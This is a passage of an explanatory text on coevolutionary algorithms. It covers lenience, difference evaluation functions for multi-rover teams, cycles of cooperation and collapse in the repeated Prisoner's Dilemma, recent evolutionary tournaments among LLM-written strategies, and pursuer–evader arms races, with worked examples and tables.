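Here g is the candidate's result with partners from the current populations, and g′ is the result it would get with its ideal partner. The designer sets δ between 0 and 1. At 0 the method is ordinary cooperative coevolution, and at 1 the current partners no longer matter.

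Their 2004 study tested how sensitive the method is to δ. Each of two populations of 32 candidates evolved one number, and the pair of numbers gave a point on a landscape with a broad low peak and a narrow high one. They made 250 runs of 50 generations at each setting. The share of runs that ended at the higher peak rose from less than 10 per cent with little bias to more than 90 per cent with strong bias.

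A small increase in δ could raise the success rate by 70 or 80 percentage points, and the δ at which this happened depended on the height of the higher peak. The climbing game has a similar threshold. With random partners, A's mixed score overtakes C's when δ passes 0.57. If the best plan's payoff were 20 instead of 11, A would overtake C at 0.25. A designer who doesn't know the payoffs therefore can't tell whether a given δ is large enough.

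Panait and colleagues suspected that adding the two results together caused the sudden jumps. The jumps disappeared when they kept the results as separate scores and chose at random which score to use each time selection compared two candidates, with δ setting the odds.

These experiments used each candidate's true ideal partner, which was easy to calculate because the researchers had written the landscape. In a real task, finding that partner could require checking every possible partner. The success rates at strong bias are therefore best read as what the method could achieve with perfect information.

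### Keeping the best of several attempts

Trying each candidate with a few partners and keeping only its best result takes less computation. In the climbing game, A and C both average 2.8 with two random partners. With three, A averages 6.6, B 5.4 and C 3.5, which is the correct ranking.

That calculation assumes the partners play all three actions equally often. If the second population has shifted to 80 per cent C, with 10 per cent each of A and B, a candidate playing A seldom meets another A and needs at least nine partners to outscore B. Extra partners are therefore most useful at the start, before the populations have settled.

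Panait, Sullivan and Luke (2013), in *Lenience towards Teammates Helps in Cooperative Multiagent Learning*, tested this idea on another landscape, with a broad peak of 950 and a narrow one of 1,050. They compared fixed numbers of partners with a schedule of ten partners for the first five generations and two after that. Every method had 17,600 team trials, so methods with more partners ran for fewer generations. The table gives averages over 250 runs. The last column is an estimate that assumes each run ended exactly on one of the two peaks, which fits the reported spread of the results.

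| Partners for each candidate | Average final score | Runs on the higher peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | about 10% |
| 5 | 1,031 | about 81% |
| 10 | 1,042 | about 92% |
| 10 at first, then 2 | 1,047 | about 97% |

Raising the fixed number of partners above eight brought almost no further gain. The schedule beat every fixed number, although it was a simple guess that the researchers had not tried to optimise.

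Panait, Tuyls and Luke (2008), in *Theoretical Advantages of Lenient Learners*, call agents "lenient" if they ignore low rewards caused by mismatched team-mates. They also apply the idea to reinforcement learning, since agents that learn separately from a shared reward have the same problem in the climbing game.

The mathematical guarantees need several conditions. According to Vo and Luke, Panait proved that two infinite populations will reach the best joint plan if the following hold:

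- each candidate's score is its best result over all possible partners;
- the algorithm uses tournament selection;
- only one joint plan is the best.

Panait, Tuyls and Luke then proved a weaker version for a limited number of random partners. For any acceptable risk of failure above zero, using enough partners keeps the risk below that level. Vo and Luke extended this proof to any number of populations. The model includes selection but no mutation or recombination, so every action must be present from the start.

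The proof doesn't make the required number of partners practical. Vo and Luke built an algorithm directly from it and tried it on a puzzle with 100 binary digits, using eight partners for each evaluation. The algorithm got stuck below the best solution and wasted many trials. In *A Visual Demonstration of Convergence Properties of Cooperative Coevolution*, Panait, Wiegand and Luke likewise identify starting populations from which neither extra partners nor a bias towards the ideal partner helps much.

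### What one rover adds to the team

In *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Evolving Coordination* (2008), Agogino and Tumer worked on the credit given to each agent instead of the choice of partners. They usually simulated 30 rovers exploring a square plane, 75 units wide, with 30 sites to observe. Each rover had sensors for nearby sites and rovers, and a small neural network that turned the readings into a movement.

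Each rover had its own population of ten networks. It picked the best of them nine times out of ten and a random one otherwise, made a mutated copy, and drove with that copy for 15 time steps. It then scored the copy, added it to the population and deleted the worst network. All the rovers did this at once, so each network's partners were whichever networks the other rovers were using at the time.

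The team's score counted only the closest observation of each site:

G = Σ (value of site) / (squared distance to the nearest rover)

The sum runs over all sites and time steps, with a minimum distance so that the score can't become infinite. A second rover next to the same site adds nothing.

Agogino and Tumer compared three ways to score a rover's network. The global score gave every rover the team's total, G. The selfish score gave each rover the value of everything it observed, whoever else was there. The third was the difference evaluation:

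D(i) = G − G(without rover i)

Suppose two rovers are both at a site worth 10, and no rover is at a second site worth 4. For simplicity, the team scores a site's full value if at least one rover is there, and nothing otherwise. The team scores 10 and would still score 10 if either rover were removed, so each contributes 0. If one rover moves to the second site, the team scores 14. Without that rover the team would score 10, so it now contributes 4.

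| Score given to the mover | Both rovers at the site worth 10 | After one moves to the site worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Global | 10 | 14 |
| Selfish | 10 | 4 |
| Difference | 0 | 4 |

The selfish score falls although the team gains, so selection would keep both rovers at the first site. The global and difference scores both rise by 4. These two scores always change by the same amount when a single rover changes its behaviour, because the team's score without that rover stays the same. A rover therefore can't raise its difference score without raising the team's score, and Agogino and Tumer call a score with this property "factored".

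The difference score's advantage over the global score appears in larger teams. If 29 other rovers are trying altered networks at the same time, and each typically moves the team's score up or down by 3 points, together they typically shift it by about 16 points (3 × √29). That easily hides the mover's 4-point effect. The difference score removes most of this noise because sites the mover doesn't affect add the same amount to both of its terms.

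This is the same credit assignment problem that the foraging robots had with large tokens, but a difference score needs no rule for deciding which agents took part.

### Results with up to 70 rovers

The difference score gave the best results in all the main comparisons. When sites gradually disappeared and new ones appeared, rovers with the selfish score improved at first, then got worse as they learned to crowd around the same valuable sites. Rovers with the global score kept improving, but slowly. With only five rovers in the same large area, the selfish score did as well as the global one, because the rovers rarely got in each other's way. The difference score's lead grew as Agogino and Tumer increased the team to 70.

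The reported gain of more than 400 per cent over the global score compares how much teams improved on rovers that moved at random. If random rovers scored 1,000, a team that scored 1,020 would have gained 20 points and a team that scored 1,100 would have gained 100, or 400 per cent more. The second team's total would be only 8 per cent higher. In the comparison of team sizes in the changing world, all the final scores, adjusted for the number of rovers, lay between 1,050 and 1,350, so the best was less than 30 per cent above the worst. Rovers clearly learned more with the difference score, but they didn't collect five times as much information.

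An earlier paper by the same researchers, Agogino and Tumer's *Efficient Evaluation Functions for Multi-Rover Systems*, describes how the scores compare over time. In a world with ten rovers and fixed sites, rovers with the selfish score did better at first than rovers with the global score, because a rover quickly learns to drive towards a site when only its own behaviour affects its score. The selfish rovers then stopped improving and the others overtook them. Rovers with the difference score did best by a wide margin. A designer who ended the experiment early could have concluded that the selfish score was better than the global one.

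### Calculating the team's score without an agent

Calculating the difference score requires estimating how the team would have done without a given rover, which is unusually easy in the rover task. If the rover is the nearest to a site, the computer replaces its observation with that of the second-nearest rover. If it isn't the nearest to any site, its difference score is zero. Agogino and Tumer also tested rovers that knew only about others within 4 units, about 1 per cent of the area. Rovers using the difference score performed almost as well as with full information, while those using the global score did much worse.

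Other tasks may offer no such shortcut. If the designer can measure only a team's total harvest, finding each agent's contribution could mean repeating the trial without that agent. A team of 30 would then need 31 trials instead of one.

Even the rover calculation is a simplification. It deletes one rover from the record of the trial but leaves the other rovers' paths unchanged. Since the rovers could sense each other, some might have taken different paths if that rover had been absent.

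Measuring an agent's contribution by removing it can also be misleading. Colby and Tumer (2012), in *Shaping Fitness Functions for Coevolving Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, tested a task in which agents had to spread out as widely as possible. The team's score was the average distance from each agent to its nearest neighbour. Removing any agent leaves more room for the rest, so by that measure every agent seemed to harm the team. Colby and Tumer instead compared each agent with a default agent whose distance from its nearest neighbour was fixed. They chose that distance themselves, and such choices become part of the fitness function.

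### The safe plan under a difference score

A score that better isolates each agent's contribution doesn't necessarily lead the team to a better joint plan. Colby and Tumer (2015), in *A Replicator Dynamics Analysis of Difference Evaluation Functions*, studied this in a model like Wiegand's, with proportional selection and two agents that choose from a fixed set of actions. Their difference score is the team's payoff minus the average payoff over all the actions the agent could have taken with the same partner, plus a constant that keeps the scores positive.

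They proved that if the best plan's action scores below the current average, its share in the next generation will be higher with the difference score than with the team's score. The share may still not rise from one generation to the next, so the proof doesn't show that the difference score cures relative overgeneralisation.

The climbing game illustrates the distinction. Adding 30 to each payoff makes them all non-negative, as the proof requires. If both populations start with equal shares of the three actions, after one generation A's share of the first population falls from 33.3 to 29.7 per cent with the team's score and to 31.0 per cent with the difference score. C's share rises in both cases.

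This happens because the difference score raises every action's average over all partners by the same 14.4 points, leaving the gaps between them unchanged. Under proportional selection, this weakens the selection pressure, so the population moves towards C more slowly. Under tournament selection it would change nothing, so in this model the difference score wouldn't help A.

But the model leaves out the main benefit of difference scores, which is that they reduce the noise from the chance choice of partners. The model scores each action against the whole of the other population, so it has no such noise. Real rovers meet one set of partners at a time, and the experiments suggest that removing the resulting noise helps a lot. This makes better behaviour easier to recognise when one agent can improve the team alone, but it doesn't make A a good choice among partners that play B.

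### An archive of good teams

In their 2012 experiments, Colby and Tumer combined the difference score with an archive of the best teams found so far. The archive supplied good partners, so the algorithm no longer needed to work out an ideal one. Other researchers had used archives of opponents in competitive coevolution, which a later case covers.

After each generation, the computer added the highest-scoring team to the archive if it beat every team already there. It then scored each agent as

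F(i) = αD(i) + (1 − α)[G(archive team with i) − G(archive team)]

D(i) is agent i's contribution to its current team. The bracketed term is the change in the best archived team's score when agent i replaces the member with the same role. Colby and Tumer set α to 0.5, which weights the two terms equally.

An archive could help in the climbing game because a team of two A-players needs to appear only once. If the actions are equally common at first, one random team in nine is of this kind. It scores 11, enters the archive and stays there. From then on, an A-player tested with the archived partner keeps the score at 11, while a C-player lowers it by 11 and a B-player by 41. But if no two A-players ever meet, the archive may hold a team of two B-players. An A-player would then lower that team's score by 37, so the archive would reinforce the poor plan.

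Colby and Tumer tested teams of 10 to 100 agents on the spreading task and on a rover task with fixed sites. The difference score alone improved team performance by up to 50 per cent over the plain team score. With the archive, the improvement was as high as 75 per cent and averaged 48.7 per cent across the experiments. The archive method also beat a combination of difference scores and lenience, and its lead over the plain team score grew with team size.

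Part of that lead may come from extra computing. The learning curves measure training in generations, but testing an agent in the archived team appears to require another simulation for each agent. The comparison therefore doesn't show which method does best with the same number of simulations.

### Jobs that need two rovers at once

Both kinds of score work poorly when no single agent's change helps the team. Suppose a site is worth 10 only if two rovers observe it together, and each of two rovers is currently scoring 4 somewhere else. If one of them goes to the shared site alone, the team's score drops from 8 to 4 and that rover's contribution drops from 4 to 0. Selection therefore discourages either rover from moving alone, even though the team would score 10 if both moved.

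The rovers can still find the plan by luck. If one controller in 50 heads for the shared site, two random partners will both do so in one trial out of 2,500. Trying each such controller with ten partners gives it an 18 per cent chance of meeting a match, but takes ten times as many trials. If two such controllers do meet, the difference score strongly favours keeping them together, because each rover then contributes the full 10.

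A designer could also give partial credit for waiting at the shared site. Selection could then favour waiting before any pair had formed, but this adds a term to the fitness function, and a rover might earn the credit by waiting alone for the whole trial.

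## The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma: cooperation that rises and collapses

A rover with a global or difference score could not gain at its team's expense, but an agent in the Prisoner's Dilemma can gain by exploiting its partner. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. The table gives the first agent's points.

| First agent | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
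|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | 3 | 0 |
| Defects | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns more whatever the partner does, so it is the only evolutionarily stable strategy in a single-round game. But two defectors earn 1 point each, while two cooperators would earn 3 each.

If the same two agents play many rounds, each can respond to the other's earlier moves. The strategy tit-for-tat cooperates in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Robert Axelrod asked game theorists to submit strategies for a computer tournament with 200 rounds per match, and tit-for-tat won.

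In 1987 Axelrod used a genetic algorithm to evolve strategies instead of collecting them. *No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) describes the design. Each strategy based its move on the last three rounds. A round has four possible outcomes, so three rounds have 64 possible histories, and the genome had one entry, "cooperate" or "defect", for each history. Six more entries covered the opening of a match, for a total of 70 entries and about 10²¹ possible strategies.

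Axelrod ran populations of 20 strategies for 50 to 150 generations with roulette-wheel selection. Strategies resembling tit-for-tat became common. They cooperated at first, punished defection and forgave a partner that went back to cooperating. Even in these short runs, cooperation sometimes collapsed into defection and later recovered. In 1991, Lindgren found similar cycles in runs of up to 90,000 generations, with strategies that could remember up to five moves.

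### How cooperation collapses

Suppose each round is followed by another with probability 0.9, so a match lasts ten rounds on average. The next table gives the average points per match for three strategies.

| Strategy | Against tit-for-tat | Against an unconditional cooperator | Against a constant defector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 30 | 30 | 9 |
| Unconditional cooperator | 30 | 30 | 0 |
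| Constant defector | 14 | 50 | 10 |

A lone defector among tit-for-tat players gets 5 points in the first round and 1 in each of the other nine, for a total of 14. The residents earn 30 with each other, so the defector can't spread. This protection depends on matches being long enough. If w is the chance of another round, tit-for-tat resists constant defectors when

3 / (1 − w) > 5 + w / (1 − w)

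which means that w must be greater than 0.5.

An unconditional cooperator among tit-for-tat players also earns 30, as do the tit-for-tat players who meet it, because nobody defects and the two strategies behave identically. The second condition for evolutionary stability requires tit-for-tat to do better than this mutant, but it only ties. Tit-for-tat is therefore neutrally stable, meaning that no rare alternative does better but some do equally well.

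Unconditional cooperators can therefore become common by luck, a process called neutral drift. If agents are replaced one at a time, a type with no advantage or disadvantage that starts as a single agent has a 1 in k chance of ever reaching k copies. In a population of 100, one unconditional cooperator has a 1 in 45 chance of reaching 45 copies. In a population of 1,000, its chance of reaching the same share is 1 in 450, but about ten times as many of these mutants appear in each generation. Drift to that share is therefore not much rarer in a larger population, though each episode takes longer.

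If unconditional cooperators make up a share x of the population and the rest play tit-for-tat, a lone defector earns

14(1 − x) + 50x = 14 + 36x

The residents still earn 30, so the defector does better than they do once x passes 4/9, or about 44 per cent.

Defectors can then spread, but they don't always take over. They earn most of their points from unconditional cooperators, whose numbers fall faster than those of tit-for-tat players. The replicator equation is a standard model of proportional selection in a very large population. In this model, if a few defectors appear when 60 per cent of the population cooperates unconditionally, they grow to about a fifth of the population and then die out. By then, unconditional cooperators have fallen to about a quarter.

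The defectors take over if tit-for-tat is rarer still. Let q be the share of tit-for-tat agents among the two cooperative types. On the boundary between recovery and collapse, the ratio of defectors to other agents is 18q − 2. That ratio is zero when q is 1/9, so a few defectors can destroy cooperation only if unconditional cooperators already exceed 8/9 of the population, or about 89 per cent. These figures assume that no further mutants appear and that chance has no effect once the defectors arrive.

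After a collapse, everyone earns 10 points per match instead of 30. A lone tit-for-tat player earns only 9, and tit-for-tat must reach about 6 per cent of the population before it outscores the defectors. García and van Veelen describe another way for cooperation to return, which also starts with neutral drift. Suspicious tit-for-tat defects in the first round and then copies its partner, so among constant defectors it always defects and scores the same as they do. Once it has drifted to about 10 per cent of the population, a strategy that cooperates for two rounds before copying its partner can spread, because it earns 27 points against suspicious tit-for-tat, though only 8.1 against a constant defector.

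### Why no strategy wins for good

Other strategies have the same weakness as tit-for-tat. In 1987 Boyd and Lorberbaum proved that no pure strategy (one that never randomises) is evolutionarily stable in this game if another round is likely enough. *In and out of equilibrium I* (García and van Veelen, 2016) found no evolutionarily stable strategy but a great many neutrally stable ones.

They also showed that every Nash equilibrium in the game is open to what they call an indirect invasion. A neutral mutant drifts in and lets another strategy spread that could not have spread before. The result covers deterministic strategies and mixtures of finitely many of them. It assumes that agents make their moves without mistakes and that mutation can eventually produce any strategy.

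Axelrod's genomes show why neutral mutants are so common. After the opening, two agents that always cooperate with each other use only one of their 64 main entries, the one for three rounds of mutual cooperation. The other 63 include all the instructions for punishing a defector. Mutations can change these entries without affecting the agents' scores, so a population can lose its defences while its agents still cooperate in every round.

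García and van Veelen tested the theory by simulating strategies that could have any number of internal states, with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0 and a 0.75 chance of another round. Indirect invasions accounted for more than 80 per cent of the moves away from an equilibrium in populations above 500, and for up to 100 per cent in populations of 1,000. Large populations spent nearly all their time at Nash equilibria but kept moving from one to another.

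They conclude that more sophisticated strategies can't prevent the cycle, and that the level of cooperation depends more on how mutation explores new strategies. The theorem doesn't cover how long a cooperative spell will last. A designer could also block some routes out of cooperation by limiting which strategies can evolve. If the only possible strategies are tit-for-tat and constant defection, unconditional cooperators can't drift in. But a genome format that allows richer behaviour will usually allow other neutral mutants.

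### Mistakes, neighbours and partner choice

Mistakes matter because they show how agents would respond to defection. In 1993 Nowak and Sigmund argued from simulations that a strategy called win-stay, lose-shift was better than tit-for-tat. Win-stay, lose-shift repeats its last move after a payoff of 5 or 3 and changes it after a payoff of 1 or 0.

Suppose one of two cooperating agents defects by mistake. Two tit-for-tat players then take turns defecting until another mistake or the end of the match. Two players using win-stay, lose-shift both defect in the next round, earn 1 each, and go back to cooperating.

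Win-stay, lose-shift also stops unconditional cooperators from drifting in. If it defects against one by mistake, it earns 5 and keeps defecting. Among tit-for-tat players, selection instead favours unconditional cooperators, because after a mistake they end the exchange of defections sooner and so score slightly more than the residents.

But constant defectors can spread directly among players using win-stay, lose-shift. Against a defector, that strategy cooperates every other round, so the defector alternately scores 5 points and 1 point. With a 0.9 chance of another round, the defector averages 31.1 points per match, just above the 30 that win-stay, lose-shift players average against each other. Raising the reward for mutual cooperation from 3 to 3.2 would keep defectors out. In 1989 Boyd showed that mistakes can make some strategies evolutionarily stable, so the general result above depends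 on flawless play.

Population structure can protect cooperation by making agents more likely to meet their own kind, as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule. Suppose an agent meets a copy of its own strategy with probability r, and a random member of the population otherwise. A rare defector then earns

10r + (1 − r)(14 + 36x)

When r is 0.2, the defector scores more than the residents' 30 points only if the share of unconditional cooperators exceeds 58 per cent, compared with 44 per cent under random matching. When r is 0.5, the defector never outscores the residents.

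Partner choice helps if a rejected defector has trouble finding another victim. An agent that leaves after one defection limits the defector to 5 points from that meeting. But if the defector finds a new cooperator every round, it still earns 50 points over ten rounds. The habit of leaving can also disappear by drift, because no agent has a reason to leave while everyone cooperates.

### When the selection method destroys a stable mixture

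Selection can also undermine a mixture of strategies that would otherwise last. In *A game-theoretic and dynamical-systems analysis of selection methods in coevolution*, Ficici, Melnik and Pollack (2005) studied games such as Hawk–Dove, whose stable state is such a mixture. Under proportional selection, the population can settle on the mixture, but truncation and other common methods can keep the population from reaching it or drive the population away from it.

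In the version of Hawk–Dove used earlier, Hawks and Doves score equally when each makes up half the population. The table shows the share of Hawks in each generation, starting from 40 per cent. For proportional selection, each payoff is 2 points higher so that none is negative.

| Generation | Proportional selection | Truncation to the top half | Tournaments of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 40% | 40% |
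| 1 | 42% | 80% | 64% |
| 2 | 43% | 60% | 41% |
| 3 | 45% | 20% | 65% |
| 4 | 46% | 40% | 42% |

When 40 per cent of the population are Hawks, a Hawk scores 0.8 points and a Dove 0.6. Proportional selection gives the Hawks slightly more offspring, and their advantage shrinks as the population approaches an even split. Truncation uses only the ranking of scores, not the size of the difference. The top half contains every Hawk and enough Doves to fill the remaining places, so the next generation has 80 per cent Hawks. The Doves then score higher, and the share of Hawks falls again.

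Starting closer to an even split doesn't help, because the same method would turn 49 per cent Hawks into 98 per cent in the next generation. Harsher truncation is worse. If the designer breeds only from the top fifth, all the parents are Hawks and the Doves disappear at once. A single Dove would then score more than the Hawks around it, but none is left to reproduce.

These calculations assume that all agents with the same strategy get the same score. If each agent met only a few opponents, scores would vary by chance and some Doves would rank above some Hawks, which would make the swings less regular.

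### Two meanings of "stable"

The all-Hawk population is stable in the sense that its make-up has stopped changing, but it is not evolutionarily stable, because any Dove that appeared would spread. Evolutionary stability means that no rare alternative can invade, whereas engineers often want to know whether a running system will settle down.

De Wilde and Briscoe (2011), in *Stability of Evolving Multi-Agent Systems*, define stability formally. They treat the whole population as moving at random between states, with probabilities that depend only on its current state. They call this system stable if the probability of finding it in each state approaches a fixed value and some states remain more likely than others, even though the population itself may keep changing.

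Suppose cooperation has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in each generation, and a 3 per cent chance of returning in each generation after a collapse. Over time, the chance that the population is cooperating approaches 75 per cent, whatever state it started in. This is stable under De Wilde and Briscoe's definition, even though every run keeps switching between cooperation and collapse, and cooperation lasts an average of 100 generations at a time.

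They also define a degree of instability from 0 to 1, which measures how widely the long-run probabilities are spread over the possible states. With these two states it is

−(0.75 log₂ 0.75 + 0.25 log₂ 0.25) = 0.81

The system is therefore both stable and highly unstable. A designer can use the long-run probabilities to work out the expected loss from collapses, even if nobody can predict when the next one will happen.

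De Wilde and Briscoe's own simulation had no such switching, because each agent's score depended on how well it matched a fixed request, whatever the other agents did. The degree of instability was zero at mutation rates up to 60 per cent and close to 0.5 at 80 per cent or more. It was also zero without mutation, but the best agents in that case reached only a twentieth to a tenth of the maximum possible score. That population had settled on a poor solution, as in premature convergence.

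### Tournaments among language models

Since 2025, researchers have run evolutionary tournaments with large language models. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. For each model and prompt style, they collected 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies and turned them into code.

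Each population had 12 agents, each with one of the three attitudes. For every match of 1,000 rounds, an agent drew a random strategy with its attitude. After all the agents had played each other, a copy of one agent, chosen with probability proportional to its score, replaced a random member of the population. This continued until all 12 had the same attitude. Without selection, an attitude's chance of taking over would equal its starting share.

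When the three attitudes started out equally common and agents made no mistakes, the aggressive attitude took over in 4 to 19 per cent of runs, depending on the model and prompt. This was below its starting share of 33 per cent, so selection worked against it. When eight of the 12 agents started out aggressive and each move had a 10 per cent chance of being reversed, it took over in 41 to 63 per cent of runs.

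Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, repeated the experiment with four newer models: GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The study used 500 runs per condition instead of 100. With equal starting shares and no mistakes, aggressive agents took over in 2 to 27 per cent of runs. Mistakes raised the percentage for all 12 combinations of model and prompt. With mistakes and an aggressive majority, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 77 per cent of runs, compared with their starting share of 67 per cent.

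In runs with an even start and no mistakes, cooperative agents won most often in ten of the 12 combinations. Chance largely decided whether cooperative or neutral strategies took over, because the two often behaved almost identically. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the default prompt, each won 49 per cent of runs, which is what neutral drift would produce. The rate of aggressive takeovers is therefore more informative than the number of combinations in which cooperative agents won most often.

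Even that rate can mislead, because strategies labelled "aggressive" can behave very differently. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 criticised and rewrote its own strategies, the share of aggressive takeovers from an even start rose from 2 to 23 per cent. But the rewritten strategies were milder, averaging 2.43 points per round against each other, compared with 1.00 before, so a takeover by them does much less damage than a return to constant defection.

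The model that turns the strategies into code can also affect the result. In the study of the four newer models, each provider's model coded its own strategies, so differences in coding ability could have looked like differences in willingness to cooperate. *Not a Monolith* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) therefore used GPT-5.4 Mini to code the strategies of four Chinese models. With the default prompt, an even start and no mistakes, aggressive takeovers ranged from 1 per cent for Qwen3-Max to 9 per cent for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Cooperative agents won most often in six of 12 combinations when GPT-5.4 Mini wrote the code, and in nine when a different model did.

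None of these runs could show cooperation rising and then collapsing. They had no mutation, so each run ended when one attitude took over, and no other attitude could later invade a cooperative population.

In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025), the models chose every move during play. Most of the tournaments started with two copies each of ten standard strategies, a Gemini model and an OpenAI model. After each of the first four phases, a strategy's number of agents changed according to the square of its score relative to the average, rounded to a whole number.

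When matches had a 75 per cent chance of ending after each round, Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in only 2 per cent of its moves and grew from two agents to 16 of the 24. GPT-4o mini cooperated in 96 per cent and had died out by the third phase. Tit-for-tat can resist defectors only if the chance of another round is above 0.5, and here it was 0.25. When the chance of ending was 10 per cent, close to that in the worked example above, GPT-4o mini grew from two agents to three and Gemini stayed at two. Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each of these conditions only once, so small changes in numbers may be due to luck.

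When the chance of ending was 25 per cent, the number of agents using each strategy didn't change in the tournament with these two models, and Payne and Alloui-Cros describe the result as a stable equilibrium. The rounding may explain this stability. A strategy with two agents stays at two if its score is between about 87 and 112 per cent of the average, so some strategies could have consistently outscored others without gaining agents.

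Larger populations may behave differently. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* contrasts its findings with those of *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026), in which newer models led to worse outcomes for the group. The latter study used hundreds of agents and a different evolutionary process, and either difference could explain the disagreement.

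It also matters whether selection acts on the agents. In the evolutionary model in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026), larger payoffs increased selection pressure in a finite population and favoured agents that always defect. Five language models that were not under selection became more cooperative, taken together, as payoffs grew.

Even where selection acts, the way new agents are created can bias the result. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) discusses a 2024 experiment by Vallinder and Hughes in which agents played a repeated game about giving. In each of ten generations, the top half of the agents survived and advised new agents, which then wrote their own strategies. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and decreased among those based on GPT-4o. Since the models wrote the new strategies, these trends might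 reflect what each model tends to write rather than which strategies scored well. The market study therefore added a neutral condition without selection to separate the two effects.

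## Evolving pursuers and evaders: rivals that change without improving

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation becomes vulnerable only after neutral mutants have spread by drift. Predators and prey can start to cycle without drift, because each side's gain is the other's loss, and selection then favours whatever reverses that loss.

In *Co-evolving predator and prey robots* (1998), Nolfi and Floreano asked when such a contest produces an arms race, in which each side's improvements force the other to improve. They used two Khepera robots, the model used in the corridor experiment, in a white-walled arena 47 cm square. The predator had a camera with a 36-degree view, in which the prey appeared as a black spot at any distance. The prey had no camera but could drive at 160 mm/s, twice the predator's top speed. Both had infrared sensors with a range of 3 to 4 cm.

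A contest ended when the predator touched the prey, or after 50 seconds. The predator scored 1 for a catch and 0 otherwise, and the prey scored the opposite. Each of the 100 robots in a population had ten contests against the best opponents of the ten previous generations. The top 20 then had five offspring each. Nolfi and Floreano ran this simulation ten times, for 100 generations each. They had also run the basic experiment on real robots, with similar results, though noise eliminated some fragile strategies.

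### Four strategies in rotation

The robots evolved two broad strategies on each side. The table shows which side usually won.

| | Prey waits near a wall | Prey keeps moving fast |
|---|---|---|
| Predator chases | Predator | Prey |
| Predator waits and ambushes | Prey | Predator |

A chasing predator could catch a waiting prey because the prey's sensors had gaps at the rear left and rear right. The predator had little chance against a prey that was already moving at twice its speed. But a fast prey sooner or later came close to a predator that waited. If both waited, they never met, and the prey won when time ran out.

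No pair of strategies in the table is a Nash equilibrium, because the losing side can always win by switching. In the best run, the prey discovered fast movement in generation 21, dropped it 15 generations later, and rediscovered it in generations 58 and 98. The predators discovered the ambush in generation 10, gave it up after 28 generations, and returned to it in generation 57. The prey usually switched first.

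Some prey evolved a combined strategy, circling slowly until their sensors detected the predator and then fleeing at speed. In principle this could beat both kinds of predator, but the prey sometimes detected a predator too late if it came from a blind side.

### Why the scores don't measure progress

If every predator met every prey once, the two populations' average scores would always add up to 1, so they could never both rise, however much both sides improved. A predator population that catches half its prey in generation 10 and half in generation 90 may have improved a lot or not at all. Biologists call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to run to stay in the same place.

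In 1995, Dave Cliff and Geoffrey Miller proposed testing the best agent of each generation against the best opponents of all earlier generations. Nolfi and Floreano's version, the Master Tournament, also includes later opponents, so each robot has 100 contests. If the generation 10 predator beats 40 of the 100 prey and the generation 90 predator beats 80, the predators have become more general.

Averaged over the ten runs, the Master Tournament scores did not rise, a lack of progress that could not be seen in the selection scores. Even in the best run, periods of improvement ended in sudden drops, and predators did about as well against later generations of prey as against earlier ones.

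In some of Cliff and Miller's simulations, the sensors evolved too. Pursuers usually developed eyes at the front, and evaders had eyes that pointed sideways or backwards. Cliff and Miller reported that both sides were adapted specifically to their opponents' current strategies, although the result looks like an arms race.

### Cycling, disengagement and mediocre stable states

Watson and Pollack (2001), in *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate*, replaced the agents with numbers. This made each agent's objective quality directly visible, while selection still acted only on contest results.

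In one of their games, each agent is a pair of numbers, and higher is better for both. A contest compares only the number on which the two agents are closer. Suppose the population starts at (50, 50). A mutant at (51, 47) beats it, because the first numbers are closer and 51 is higher. An agent at (49, 48) then beats (51, 47) on the second number. But (50, 50) beats (49, 48), since it is higher on both numbers, so the three agents form a cycle like rock, paper and scissors.

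Worse, the same two steps can repeat from (49, 48). After twenty wins in a row, each over the previous champion, the agent is at (40, 30).

That sequence is possible but not typical. Funes and Pujals, in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*, studied the simplest case, in which any random mutant that beats the single agent replaces it. They proved that if mutations are equally likely in all directions, the agent in this game improves at a steady average speed. Half the winning mutations lower the sum of the two numbers, but the other half raise it by about 2.4 times as much on average. In other games the cycles cancel out exactly and the agent wanders at random. In the worst games, it moves steadily towards agents that its own ancestors would beat.

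Whole populations can do worse than this single agent. *Co-evolutionary Design II*, Noble's lecture on Watson and Pollack's results, describes the same rule applied to ten numbers per agent. Selection sometimes lowered objective quality, which random drift could not explain.

Disengagement happens when one side wins every contest. Suppose each agent is a number and the higher number wins. If one population contains 40, 43 and 45 and the other contains 60, 62 and 65, every agent in the first scores 0 and every agent in the second scores 1. Because scores are equal within each population, selection cannot favour 45 over 40 or 65 over 60.

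*Substitution of the Fittest* (Alcaraz-Herrera and Cartlidge, 2021) demonstrated this with agents made of 100 binary digits, where an agent's value was its number of ones. When mutation favoured neither ones nor zeros, both populations reached the maximum of 100, although mutation alone would have taken them only to about 50. When mutation favoured ones in one population and zeros in the other, the populations disengaged. Without selection, those biases carry the populations towards averages of 75 and 25, so the losing population has little chance of catching up.

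Too few contests can have the same effect. In Watson and Pollack's experiment, two populations of 25 reached the maximum when each agent faced 15 opponents. Noble reports that the populations repeatedly disengaged when each agent faced only one.

A mediocre stable state is the coevolutionary counterpart of a local optimum. The two populations settle into a balance in which selection no longer improves them overall, though much better strategies exist. In another of Watson and Pollack's games, a contest compares only the number on which the agents differ most, so selection can overlook a weakness. Against an opponent at (30, 30), agents at (70, 20) and (70, 50) both win on the first number, so the second agent gains nothing from its extra 30 points. With ten numbers, the populations specialised in a few at a time and never produced good all-rounders.

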